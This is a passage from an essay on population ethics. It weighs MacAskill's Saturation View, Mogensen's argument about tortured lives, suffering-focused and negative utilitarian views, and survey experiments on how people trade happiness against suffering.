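3. Each total goes through a curve that levels off, so similar experiences add less and less.
4. The results for the bads, summed over all types, are subtracted from the results for the goods.

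In the full theory, an experience also contributes to the totals of similar types. MacAskill compares this to lights above a colour wheel, where each new experience brightens its own colour and those nearby. In one toy version with nine types in a square grid, a world full of copies of one experience can never score above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

If we leave out these overlaps, the formula is

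V = Σ [gₜ/(1 + gₜ) − bₜ/(1 + bₜ)]

where *gₜ* and *bₜ* are the amounts of good and bad of type *t*, and Σ means that we add up the results for all types. Suppose the 1,000 units of good in the running example are spread evenly over 100 types. Each type has 10 units and contributes 10/11, so the goods are worth 90.9. If the ten units of bad all belong to one type, they subtract 0.9. If they belong to ten different types, each subtracts one half, and together they subtract 5.

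| Types of good | Types of bad | Value of goods | Value of bads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | −0.909 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 90.9 | −0.9 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 90.9 | −5 | 85.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | −5 | 495 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | −5 | −4.0 |

The first row is the same as separate aggregation with one overall ceiling, under which the suffering removes 91 per cent of the value. With 100 types of good, it removes only 1 or 5.5 per cent, because one type of suffering can subtract at most 1, while the goods can add up to nearly 100. Similarly, the civilisation that fills 10²² stars with goods and one star with bads keeps about 99 per cent of its value, instead of half, if its goods cover all 100 types and its bads cover only one.

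However, this protection depends on the suffering being uniform. A hundred units of suffering, one of each type, would subtract 50 and halve the value of even the largest civilisation. MacAskill thinks a near-perfect future would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. With 10²⁴ types, halving the value would take 10²⁴ units of varied suffering, so the extreme sensitivity to one bad star could largely disappear. Uniformity also limits how much bliss counts. In the last row of the table, a thousand units of identical bliss cannot make up for ten different kinds of misery, so that future is worse than extinction.

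We can't learn how many types there are from any fact outside ethics. MacAskill says we can treat types, and the distances between them, simply as devices for building a plausible theory. Paolo Lammens, commenting on Forethought's post, objected to the related assumption that barely good experiences can fill only a small part of the space of types, calling it an ad hoc patch to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A theory may reasonably draw on our judgments about cases, but here a great deal depends on those judgments, since the table's values for the same goods and bads range from −4 to 495.

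### Three ways to count the bads

MacAskill considers three ways to extend the view to negative experiences. The bads could add up linearly, with no floor. They could have a floor as deep as the ceiling is high, as in the table above, or a deeper one. We can illustrate the deeper floor with the curve 10*b*/(10 + *b*) for the bads of each type, which subtracts at most 10 but counts the first small amount of suffering the same as before. Each future in the next table has 1,000 units of good spread over 100 types.

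| Treatment of bads | 10 units of one type | 10 units over ten types | 1 million units of each of 100 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 80.9 | 80.9 | about −100 million |
| Floor as deep as the ceiling | 90.0 | 85.9 | −9.1 |
| Floor ten times as deep | 85.9 | 81.8 | −909 |

The last column shows that a floor can hide a large amount of suffering. If the floor is as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, 100 million units of suffering alongside 1,000 units of good come to only −9.1.

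MacAskill's main objection to having no floor is that it brings back fanaticism, together with a reversed form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In the reversed form, a vast population in bliss, plus enough lives that are very slightly bad, is worse than an enormous amount of extreme suffering. Combining the two problems gives what he calls the Fanatical Reverse Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one option fills a billion galaxies with suffering for certain. The other fills a billion times as many with bliss, but carries a chance of one in Graham's number that a great many lives just short of worth living will exist too. Without a floor, the first option can be better. (Graham's number has far too many digits to write out in the observable universe.)

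To see how this happens with smaller numbers, suppose the certain suffering is worth −10⁹ and the bliss is worth almost its ceiling of 100. Now add a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that 10¹¹² people live at −0.01 each. Together these lives would be worth −10¹¹⁰, so the chance of them is worth −10¹⁰, ten times as bad as the certain suffering. Under plain subtraction, a remote chance of enough such lives is also worse than the certain suffering, but more bliss can offset that chance, which is impossible when the goods have a ceiling.

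MacAskill's other reason for treating bads like goods is a comparison between two hells. In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each suffer a different torture, and some suffer slightly less than others. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. MacAskill is inclined to think that Diverse Hell is worse, but admits that this intuition is less clear than the one about varied joys. Traditional hells, such as Dante's and those of Buddhism, usually contain many punishments, but this is weak evidence that variety makes a hell worse, because the punishments are meant to fit different sins. Monotony can also add to suffering, as it does for Sisyphus, who must roll a boulder uphill forever.

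Suppose each hell holds 1,000 people, each with a welfare of −1 in Uniform Hell and between −0.9 and −1 in Diverse Hell. If each type of experience has its own floor, as deep as the ceiling is high, Uniform Hell scores −0.999 and Diverse Hell scores below −470. On this view, replacing the varied tortures with identical, slightly worse ones would be a huge improvement, although it would make most of the victims worse off and none better off. JKM, a commenter on the April post, thought that only the amount of suffering should count, which makes Diverse Hell the better of the two. JKM would choose to endure a slightly milder torture forever rather than alternate between it and the worst possible one.

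Thornley made a related objection about goods, that moving from identical to varied joys makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill replied on his newsletter in May 2026 that saying variety is valuable is a claim about the pattern of value in the world, not about each person. He compared valuing variety to choosing a life of many wonderful experiences over one in which the best moment repeats forever. The comparison is less persuasive for suffering, because someone who had to endure a thousand days of torture might well choose the least painful kind every day.

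MacAskill also said that the view does not have to treat Diverse Hell as worse, because it could recognise many types of good experience but only one type of bad. In the running example, a single curve for all bads with a floor of −100, such as −100*b*/(100 + *b*), would subtract 9.1 however varied the ten units of suffering were. This removes the penalty for variety only by making every kind of suffering reduce the importance of every other kind. A new form of torture would count for less because so many people had already suffered from other causes.

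### Cheap suffering

If badness has any floor, adding suffering barely lowers a world's value once the world contains enough similar suffering. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose a world already contains a million units of one kind of torture. Adding a trillion more lowers the world's value by less than a millionth. Adding a barely good life, with a welfare of 0.001, raises the value by about a thousandth if the life consists of new types of experience, so adding both the torture and the life makes the world better.

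Tobias Häberli argued in a comment of 29 April 2026 that the draft understated how bad this is. A victim's torture is no less terrible because other people have suffered something similar. Häberli added that, on this view, how much it matters to prevent such torments here would depend on whether distant aliens had gone through similar ones, which we could never learn. On the simplified curve, preventing one unit of a torture is about four times as valuable if there are a million other units as it is if there are two million.

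MacAskill replies to such worries that the lives of aliens and ancient Egyptians affect the value of ours only if their experiences are sufficiently similar to ours and there are very many such lives. Häberli accepted that the view behaves well in ordinary circumstances, but pointed out that the Repugnant Conclusion also requires an extraordinary number of lives. A theory designed to avoid bad results in enormous populations therefore cannot dismiss its own bad results on the grounds that they arise only in such populations.

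A reader of Forethought's newsletter described a starker case. If certain kinds of bliss and torment are already common enough, it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat an M&M, provided that nobody had ever tasted anything like it. In a finite version, two million people are in one kind of bliss, each with a welfare of 1, and one million are in one kind of torment, each with a welfare of −1. Moving a million people from bliss to torment lowers the total by about 0.000001, while a new pleasure worth 0.00001 raises it by ten times as much.

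The problem would be more pressing in an infinite universe, which might already contain an infinite amount of every possible experience. If we measured value with ordinary numbers, adding any finite amount of suffering would then make the world no worse. MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a universe, and leans towards using hyperreal numbers, which include some that are greater than zero but smaller than any positive ordinary number. An extra torture would then make the world worse, but only by an infinitesimal amount.

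MacAskill's best defence is that every view with a floor has a similar problem if it ranks options by expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains enormous suffering. You can do nothing, or choose an option that adds one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. With a floor, the option can be better than doing nothing, even on a view that has no types and gives no weight to variety. So we must accept fanaticism, let added suffering count for very little in worlds that are already terrible, or depart from expected value in some way. MacAskill still calls the difficulty with very negative worlds the strongest argument against the Saturation View, but says that every alternative he knows of has some extremely implausible implications.

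Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* raises the same dilemma. If the badness of suffering has a cap, a billion tortured lives could count the same as a trillion, and if it has none, tiny probabilities dominate every calculation. The article concludes that theorists should stop trying to compute the value of futures and leave people to discover what is worth wanting. But the dilemma remains without a formula, because Beckstead and Thomas's series of trades requires only that people rank each prospect against the next. Anyone who must choose between certain harm and a small risk of greater harm has to make such comparisons.

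### How deep a floor could be

MacAskill proposes two ways to make it rarer for extra suffering to count for little. One is a curve that stays almost straight until it nears its limit. His example is *x*/(1 + *x*¹⁰)^(1/10), which is within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its limit of 1. With this curve, a great deal of suffering would count almost as it does under plain subtraction. But near its limit the curve levels off abruptly. At *x* = 2 it has reached 0.9999, so doubling the suffering from there, or multiplying it by a trillion, makes almost no difference.

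The other option is to put the floor very far down. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the floor is −1 billion, with the first units of suffering still counting about −1 each. On the curve −*Fb*/(*F* + *b*), where *b* is the number of units of suffering and *F* is a billion, one more unit lowers the value of the world by 0.998 if there are already a million units, by a quarter if there are a billion, and by about a millionth if there are a trillion. Extra suffering then counts for little only in worlds that are almost unimaginably bad. But a chance of slightly more than one in a billion of a world near the floor would outweigh the near-certainty of the best possible future. A deeper floor makes the victims in terrible worlds count for more, but it also lets smaller chances of such worlds dominate our choices.

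If the floor is deeper than the ceiling is high, a finite amount of suffering can be too much for any amount of happiness to outweigh. In the example with 100 types and a floor ten times as deep, the goods can never be worth more than 100. The bads subtract that much once there are about 111 units of suffering spread evenly over the types, and beyond this point no amount of happiness, however varied, can make the future better than extinction. If the floor is exactly as deep as the ceiling is high, enough varied happiness can outweigh any finite amount of suffering. MacAskill finds it natural that the worst possible future should be worse than the best is good, and he is unsure whether it is a problem for the theory or a point in its favour that no good can outweigh some amounts of suffering.

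## Views on which good cannot make up for extreme suffering

Some philosophers hold that certain suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can make up for it, even if the value of happiness has no upper limit. They hold this as a direct moral judgment, rather than deriving it from an assumption that the worst suffering is worse than the greatest happiness is good. Much of the view's appeal comes from two thought experiments.

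William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), imagined a world in which millions of people are permanently happy on the one condition that a "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" leads a life of lonely torture. Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) describes a city whose prosperity and beauty depend in the same way on one child, who sits starving and covered in sores in a locked room. Both would vanish if anyone rescued the child. Most citizens learn to live with this, but a few walk out of the city and never return.

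We might recoil from these bargains because the resulting world is bad, because it is wrong to use a person like this, or because we don't want to be accomplices. A value function measures only how bad the world is.

James himself was making a psychological point, that some moral feelings do not come from associations with pleasure and pain. His evidence was how hideous it would be to enjoy happiness "deliberately accepted as the fruit of such a bargain". He was judging the act of accepting the bargain, and he did not say that the resulting world would be worse than no world. Later in the address he wrote that any desire is "imperative to the extent of its amount", which suggests that the wishes of millions could outweigh those of one.

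Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) gives a similar reading of Omelas. He thinks readers sympathise with the people who leave because what the city does to the child is wrong. Leaving doesn't help her, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit than as an attempt to improve the world. Mogensen then changes the story so that the child lives in a far-off country and the city gains nothing from her misery, but rescuing her would still destroy the city's happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there. Jamie Mayerfeld, a philosopher Mogensen discusses, says his own reaction to James's case survives such a change.

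The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* objects that the new version still involves destroying a city, which might be bad for reasons other than the lost happiness. A fairer test would start with no one in existence and ask whether to create both the city and the child. It also objects that the child's misery is mild compared with the worst possible suffering. Both objections are reasonable, but they mean that the original stories reveal little about the running example, in which nobody's flourishing depends on the ten units of suffering.

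### Balancing off and defeat

In 1968 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew a distinction that clarifies what it could mean for suffering to "cancel" the good. In some wholes, good parts balance off bad ones, and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. In others, the whole defeats the value of a part, so the part contributes less than it would be worth on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* compares taking pleasure in Smith's pleasure with taking equal pleasure in Jones's pain. The second state is worse even if Jones's pain is imaginary, so subtracting his pain can't explain the difference.

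Zimmerman (2015) gives a numerical example of such a case in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*. If John's pleasure is worth +5 and his being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, the remaining −15 must come from how the parts fit together. Zimmerman doubts that malicious pleasure works like this, but he gives useful names to three degrees of defeat. Mitigation leaves the good part with some of its value, nullification leaves it with none, and inversion makes it contribute something bad. The three give very different results in the running example.

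| How the suffering affects the goods | Contribution of the goods | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing off, exchange rate 1 | 1,000 | 990 |
| Balancing off, exchange rate 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mitigation by half | 500 | 490 |
| Nullification | 0 | −10 |
| Inversion, with an illustrative −100 | −100 | −110 |

Chisholm's formal definition of defeat, quoted in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity* (Lemos 2010), doesn't use sums. A whole defeats some of the goodness of a part if that part is better than the whole, and if any bad part that is worse than the whole lies inside the good part. The second condition rules out ordinary balancing off, and it is also quite strict. In the running example, the suffering is separate from the goods and worth −10, so the goods count as defeated only if the whole future is worth −10 or less. The mitigated value of 490 would not qualify.

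Defeat also requires some connection between the parts. Pleasure at someone's pain loses value because it is pleasure about the pain, and the citizens of Omelas know that their happiness depends on a child's suffering. If the flourishing people in the running example neither know about the suffering nor gain from it, it is hard to see how their happiness could be worth less. We could say it is worth less because their society is to blame for letting the suffering happen, but then the same amount of suffering from an unavoidable disease would not cancel any of the happiness's value.

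A whole can also defeat something bad within it. Feeling pain at one's own misconduct may be less bad than the pain alone, and an ugly patch of colour can belong to a beautiful painting. Chisholm suggested that God might permit evils because the world as a whole defeats them. Marilyn McCord Adams, in *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, argues that this isn't enough for the worst evils. She imagines a truck driver who accidentally runs over his own child, and asks whether he could be consoled by learning that the death was necessary for a world with the best balance of good over evil. Adams believes closeness to God can defeat such horrors, but only within the life of the person who suffers them. Without that religious belief, her argument leaves many horrors undefeated, though other people's happiness might still balance them off.

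Someone who thinks that no amount of good can make up for extreme suffering can still think that happiness keeps its full value. Two thousand units of good can be better than one thousand, even if no number of units is enough to make up for the suffering. Mogensen constructs an argument that no amount is enough, but does not endorse it.

### Mogensen's argument

The conclusion is that there is some kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one such life to the world makes it worse, however many good lives we add at the same time and however good they are. Mogensen derives this from five premises:

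1. **Completeness.** Any two populations can be ranked, if only as equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** "At least as good as" is transitive.
3. **Separability.** Adding the same people to two populations does not change which is better.
4. **Priority of torture.** Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
5. **Outweighing.** Whatever good lives we add, adding enough bad lives alongside them makes the world worse, even if each bad life falls just short of being worth living.

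A lousy life is one that falls just short of being worth living. The proof first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as a million lousy lives. By separability, this comparison would still hold if we added another tortured life to both sides, or another million lousy lives. So two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life and a million lousy ones, which would be at least as good as two million lousy ones. Repeating this, ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten million billion lousy ones, which contradicts the priority of torture. The same reasoning works for any starting number of lousy lives.

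If we add a thousand excellent lives to the world, then by the outweighing premise, some number of lousy lives, say five million, would make the whole addition bad. One tortured life is worse than five million lousy ones, so adding one tortured life instead, along with the thousand excellent lives, would be even worse. If we add a trillion excellent lives, it may take far more lousy lives to outweigh them, but one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.

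The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. Giving up separability brings back the objection about the ancient Egyptians. Completeness is easier to reject, but rejecting it achieves little, because the other premises still imply that no good can make up for some number of tortured lives. Mogensen cites one estimate on which we should expect 10²⁸ people to live in the future. If the number is ten billion, that is only one in 10¹⁸ of them. Without completeness, it also remains true that adding good lives along with a single tortured one is never at least as good as adding nobody.

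Plain subtraction is incompatible with the priority of torture. If ten billion people each have a welfare of −100, their total is −1 trillion. Slightly more than 100 trillion people at −0.01 have a lower total, so plain subtraction implies that their population is worse. The philosopher Tim Mulgan calls this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and finds it at least as repugnant as Parfit's original. Other philosophers do not find it repugnant, and Mogensen suggests that his own argument may be a reason to accept it. We could instead say that the two populations are incomparable. But then, if the other premises hold and the future will contain enough tortured lives, it would not be worse for all sentient life to end now, however blissful everyone else would be.

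To reject the outweighing premise is to hold that some lives are so good that adding them makes up for any number of lousy ones. One such theory gives each life two scores, one for deep matters such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. It totals the two scores separately across lives and uses the trivial total only to break ties. If an excellent life scores (1, 0) and a lousy one (0, −1), an excellent life and a billion lousy ones total (1, −1,000,000,000), which is better than an empty world's (0, 0). Agony would lower the first score, so enough excellent lives could still make up for it.

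This choice also affects how we evaluate the present world. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants, hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish and 20 billion chickens alive at any one time. Many animals live so briefly, or have such limited experience, that their lives may be only slightly bad even if they are not worth living. If enough slightly bad lives always outweigh good ones, the number of these animals could make the world bad overall. An optimist can reject that premise and say that no number of slightly bad lives outweighs the best human lives.

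The premise about torture is the most doubtful basis for the argument. It already assumes that no finite amount of mild misery is as bad as agony, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. It is also most plausible when ten billion people are in agony, and someone who accepts it in that case may be surprised that separability commits them to accepting it for one person.

### Scoring the running example

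Some views go further than Mogensen's conclusion and deny that anything is good apart from its role in preventing bad things. Teo Ajantaival calls these views minimalist in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), and traces many of them to Buddhist and Epicurean thought. On a minimalist view, friendship or music has value because of how it relates to something bad, for example because it relieves loneliness or pain. If suffering is the only bad, a future's value is −*b*.

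A less radical view accepts that happiness is good in itself but gives absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering. It assigns each possible future two numbers, one for the amount of extreme suffering and one for the balance of everything else. The future with less extreme suffering is better, and the second number matters only if the first is tied. Philosophers call this lexical priority because a dictionary likewise orders words by their second letter only if their first letters match.

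| Future | Subtraction | Minimalist view | Priority for extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 good, 10 extreme suffering | 990 | −10 | (−10, 1,000) |
| 1,000 good, 10 mild suffering | 990 | −10 | (0, 990) |
| 1,000 good, no suffering | 1,000 | 0 | (0, 1,000) |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Both views rank the running example below extinction if its ten units of suffering are extreme, but only the minimalist view does if they are mild. The two views also disagree about a future with a thousand units of good and no suffering. This future is far better than extinction on the view that gives priority to extreme suffering, but equal in value to extinction on the minimalist view. Both views avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because on either view tiny pleasures can never make up for agony.

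No single number can replace the pairs in the last column if we assign values by gambles. Suppose a gamble leads either to the best future, which has no extreme suffering, or to a future with extreme suffering. The gamble is worse than extinction unless the best future is certain. This violates the continuity condition and makes risk very hard to handle. If every chance of extreme suffering counts, a one-in-a-trillion difference in that chance outweighs any amount of happiness. If only chances above some limit count, we need to explain why that limit matters.

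Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), discusses both views as forms of negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimise suffering. He writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported it. Simon Knutsson answers with a list of sympathetic philosophers, which corrects the history but doesn't affect the objections to the theory. J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", Clark Wolf defended a version for choices about population, and Thomas Metzinger has proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism".

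### Paradise with a small hell

Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose nearly everything, leaving its people with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Someone who counts only suffering has no reason to prevent this. Someone who counts happiness but gives any suffering priority over it would also give up the whole utopia if that spared one inhabitant a thumb prick from a rose thorn.

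Magnus Vinding's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) gives minimalists a way to explain why such verdicts seem so wrong. Bliss has many useful effects in practice, so we are used to treating it as valuable, and we find it hard to ignore those effects in thought experiments that exclude them. This may explain some of the intuition. But Ord's utopia has no suffering for bliss to relieve, and most people would still think its inhabitants lose something by ending up with muzak and potatoes.

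Giving priority only to extreme suffering avoids both of Ord's cases, but it still ranks a paradise of any size below an empty world if one inhabitant leads a tortured life. Defenders can reply that the person in the small hell suffers far more than the child in Omelas, and that nobody should create such a person for the sake of others' pleasure. Vinding's book on suffering-focused ethics argues for this in a chapter called "Creating Happiness at the Price of Suffering Is Wrong". The reply is strongest when the happiness depends on the suffering. If the hell is an accident on a distant planet, the reply relies on the claim that the world is bad, and Mogensen and Mayerfeld report opposite intuitions about whether it is.

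The result also depends heavily on whether the priority applies to whole lives or to moments. Mogensen's conclusion is about whole lives, so an hour of agony in an otherwise wonderful life need not count as suffering that good cannot make up for. If the priority applies to moments, that hour is enough to make a paradise worse than nothing.

In *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), Johan Gustafsson looked for counterexamples to negative utilitarianism that do not also count against classical utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness at an exchange rate of 1. His main case compares two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person suffers a century of torture and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If a century of torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks, anyone who minimises total pain must choose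 the second outcome once there are more than a billion people. Yet the first seems better for everyone, and it is also more equal.

Vinding points out that this doesn't affect views on which torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. He also gives a counterexample to classical utilitarianism. In one outcome, everyone has a century without pleasure or pain. In the other, one person endures a century of torture, while everyone else has 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. If the century of torture counts as −100,000 and each tiny pleasure as 0.001, the second outcome has the higher total once more than 100 million people get the extra pleasure.

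Gustafsson had answered a milder case of this kind by suggesting that people who reject it may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding replies that this assumes that pleasures can make up for pains at all, which is the point in dispute. Vinding's example shows that plain subtraction can also require torture for tiny benefits. Giving priority to extreme suffering avoids both Gustafsson's main case and Vinding's.

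Ord considers another objection the most important. People accept some suffering for greater happiness in their own lives, such as by going to the gym or staying hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, measured by their effect on wellbeing. If suffering counts ten times as much, the deal's value is 10 − 50 = −40 per person, so the theory implies that the deal is bad even though it benefits everyone. Giving priority only to extreme suffering allows these everyday bargains but forbids similar ones that involve agony. Vinding replies on behalf of people who evaluate moments rather than lives, and who think pleasure at one time cannot compensate for what the same person experiences at another. Their view is consistent, but it is incompatible with the idea that people can sensibly accept a bad day for a good year.

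### The line between bearable and unbearable suffering

If extreme suffering has absolute priority and mild suffering doesn't, the change must happen somewhere between them. Ord imagines a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the next, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. With 1,000 steps, each at most twice as bad as the one below, agony is at most about 10³⁰¹ times as bad as a pinprick. Some amount of happiness can make up for a pinprick, so if happiness has no ceiling, a vastly greater amount can make up for agony. The forum post *Against negative utilitarianism* gives a physical version, in which scalding water gradually cools until it is only slightly unpleasant. If extreme suffering had absolute priority, one more degree would have to make an infinite difference at some temperature.

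Gustafsson compares two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss and then one person feels the briefest, mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just short of severe. If avoiding severe pain takes strict priority, the second outcome is better, however many people there are.

Vinding's first answer is to accept a sharp line and place it where there seems to be a difference in kind, such as between discomfort and real pain. He adds that almost every theory has sharp lines. For a classical utilitarian, for example, one barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no value to add up, while a century of almost-severe pain is already very bad. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why no amount of that pain could be as bad as one brief pain that is scarcely more intense.

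His other answer is that extreme suffering can be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp line between them. If "worse than" is transitive, this requires some comparisons in the middle of the series to have no definite answer. That is plausible, since few people could say how many years of a dull ache are as bad as a day of moderate pain. But the theory then no longer gives clear verdicts about much of the suffering in that middle range.

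Knutsson suggests a third option, in which extra happiness has diminishing value. If *g* units of good have a value of *g*/(1 + *g*), as in the earlier curve, and each unit of suffering has a value of −1, it takes 9 units of good to make up for 0.9 units of suffering, 99 for 0.99, and 999 for 0.999. No amount of good makes up for a full unit, even though the badness of suffering increases smoothly. Ord recognises this possibility but finds it unintuitive, because extra happiness cannot keep improving the world by even a tiny fixed amount, though anyone who accepts a ceiling on goodness has already accepted that. But this approach gives agony no special status, since enough pinpricks would also add up to one unit of suffering, which no amount of happiness could outweigh.

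### The empty world

In 1945, Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" and that we should aim for the least amount of avoidable suffering. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this would favour destroying the world, and Popper replied that he had meant it as a rule of thumb for public policy. If Popper's view is read as a claim about value, the objection is that it wrongly implies an empty world is the best possible one.

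Richard Yetter Chappell argues that any adequate moral theory must rank utopia above an empty void. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* disputes this. In earlier work, Chappell assumed that it is good in itself for "awesome lives" to exist. Minimalists reject that assumption, and Ajantaival has argued that an empty world is not even suboptimal. The comments on Mogensen add that our horror at an empty world may be horror at death or murder, which such a world need not involve, or the result of an evolved bias towards existence.

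These explanations work better against Smart than against Chappell. Chappell compares a flourishing world with one that never had any inhabitants, so nobody dies in the comparison. Evolution presumably shaped our feelings about pain too, so an evolutionary explanation alone can't justify trusting those feelings while distrusting our attachment to existence. The objection is therefore serious for minimalists, who must say that even a flawless utopia is no better than nothing.

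If only extreme suffering takes priority, a flawless utopia can be much better than an empty world. But a large future is unlikely to be flawless. If 10²⁸ people will live, each person's risk of a tortured life must be below one in 10²⁸ for the expected number of such lives to be less than one. Mogensen notes that we could define a tortured life so narrowly that perhaps nobody will ever live one. This would protect the value of the future, but the definition would exclude most of the suffering that made the view attractive.

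The comments on Mogensen offer a different defence. Mogensen's conclusion compares tortured lives only with good lives, so other bads, such as violent death or frustrated wishes, could still make the end of the world worse than its continuation. These bads come from the way a world becomes empty, so they don't make a world that was always empty any worse.

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that Smart's objection gives no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, because that theory would also favour killing everyone if the killer could replace them with beings whose total happiness was sufficiently greater.

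## How people weigh suffering against happiness in experiments

Philosophers who write about tortured children and flawless utopias mostly rely on their own reactions, and Mogensen and Mayerfeld reacted in opposite ways to much the same case. Psychologists have begun to put such questions to larger groups. The main experiments are in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which Mogensen co-wrote. The paper reports nine online experiments with Americans. Its abstract gives 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the checks.

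### How many happy people a world needs

In three of the experiments, participants stated what percentage of a world's people would have to be happy, with the rest unhappy, for it to be better that the world existed than not. In Study 1a, 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, where the happy ones always felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said 76 per cent would have to be happy, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

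Some participants answered a different version, in which everyone in the world was happy part of the time and in torment the rest. They wanted 75 per cent of the time to be happy, the same proportion as when the happiness and suffering fell in different lives. Parfit, by contrast, thought that happiness might compensate for suffering only within the same life.

Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in Study 1b Caviola and colleagues gave 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. The table compares participants' average answers with the results of plain subtraction at an exchange rate of 1, taking "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100. The last column gives the exchange rate at which subtraction would match the participants' answers.

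| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy | Share under subtraction | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely | Extremely | 72% | just over 50% | 2.6 |
| Mildly | Mildly | 65% | just over 50% | 1.8 |
| Extremely | Mildly | 62% | about 1% | 162 |
| Mildly | Extremely | 82% | about 99% | 0.05 |

No single exchange rate comes close to fitting all four rows. Going by the averages, a world is worth having if 18 per cent of its people are in extreme misery and everyone else is very slightly content, but not if half are in bliss and half are mildly unhappy. Participants seem to have started from the number of happy people and adjusted only a little for how intense the feelings were.

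Study 1c was designed to remove differences in intensity. Its 278 participants read that the happiness and unhappiness were both mild and exactly equal, so that anyone in that world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. On average, they required 62 per cent of people to be happy, or people to be happy 60 per cent of the time, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants answered either 50 or 51. Many people therefore weigh equal happiness and suffering equally, while others want a larger surplus of happiness.

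The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper in July 2025. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, finds some of the results apparently contradictory and says the paper overlooks one possible explanation. According to David Reinstein's summary for an online forum, this explanation is that the direction of the question may have created the asymmetry. Reinstein reports that Bruers suggests also asking what percentages would make the world negative overall.

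Suppose someone wants 62 per cent of people to be happy before calling a world good, and 62 per cent to be unhappy before calling it bad. This person treats happiness and suffering alike and regards the worlds in between as neither good nor bad. These answers would fit a range of exchange rates from about 0.6 to 1.6, close to the range in Thornley's illustration. Caviola and colleagues did not ask how many people must be unhappy for a world to be bad, and Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

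### Changing the question

Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. In a pilot version, participants stated how many extremely happy people a world would need for each extremely unhappy person. The median answer was 8.5, but when people answered in percentages, the median was equivalent to between 3 and 4. Both formats measure the same thing, since a ratio of 8.5 to 1 means that 89 per cent of people are happy.

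Another pilot asked 172 people to imagine a button that would create a new world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant would press it only if at least 1,000 people were happy, a ratio of 100 to 1. These numbers happen to match the running example, which is worth nothing at that ratio. It is worth 970 at 3 to 1 and 915 at 8.5 to 1.

Part of the gap may come from asking people whether they would create a world, since they can refuse to create victims without judging the world bad, just as someone can walk away from Omelas without judging it bad. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people generally required more happiness to say they would create a population than to call it good, though the researchers warn that other differences in wording could also have contributed.

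Buttons also affected judgments about single lives. In a pilot with 101 people, creating a happy person with a magical machine scored 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), barely above the midpoint of 4. Creating an unhappy person scored 1.4, far below it. The asymmetry disappeared in Study 2b, where 369 people judged how an extra person would change a world, with no button involved. Adding an extremely happy person to an empty world scored 5.6 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 2.4, almost equally far from the midpoint. In a world that already held ten billion neutral people, the scores were 4.7 and 3.1.

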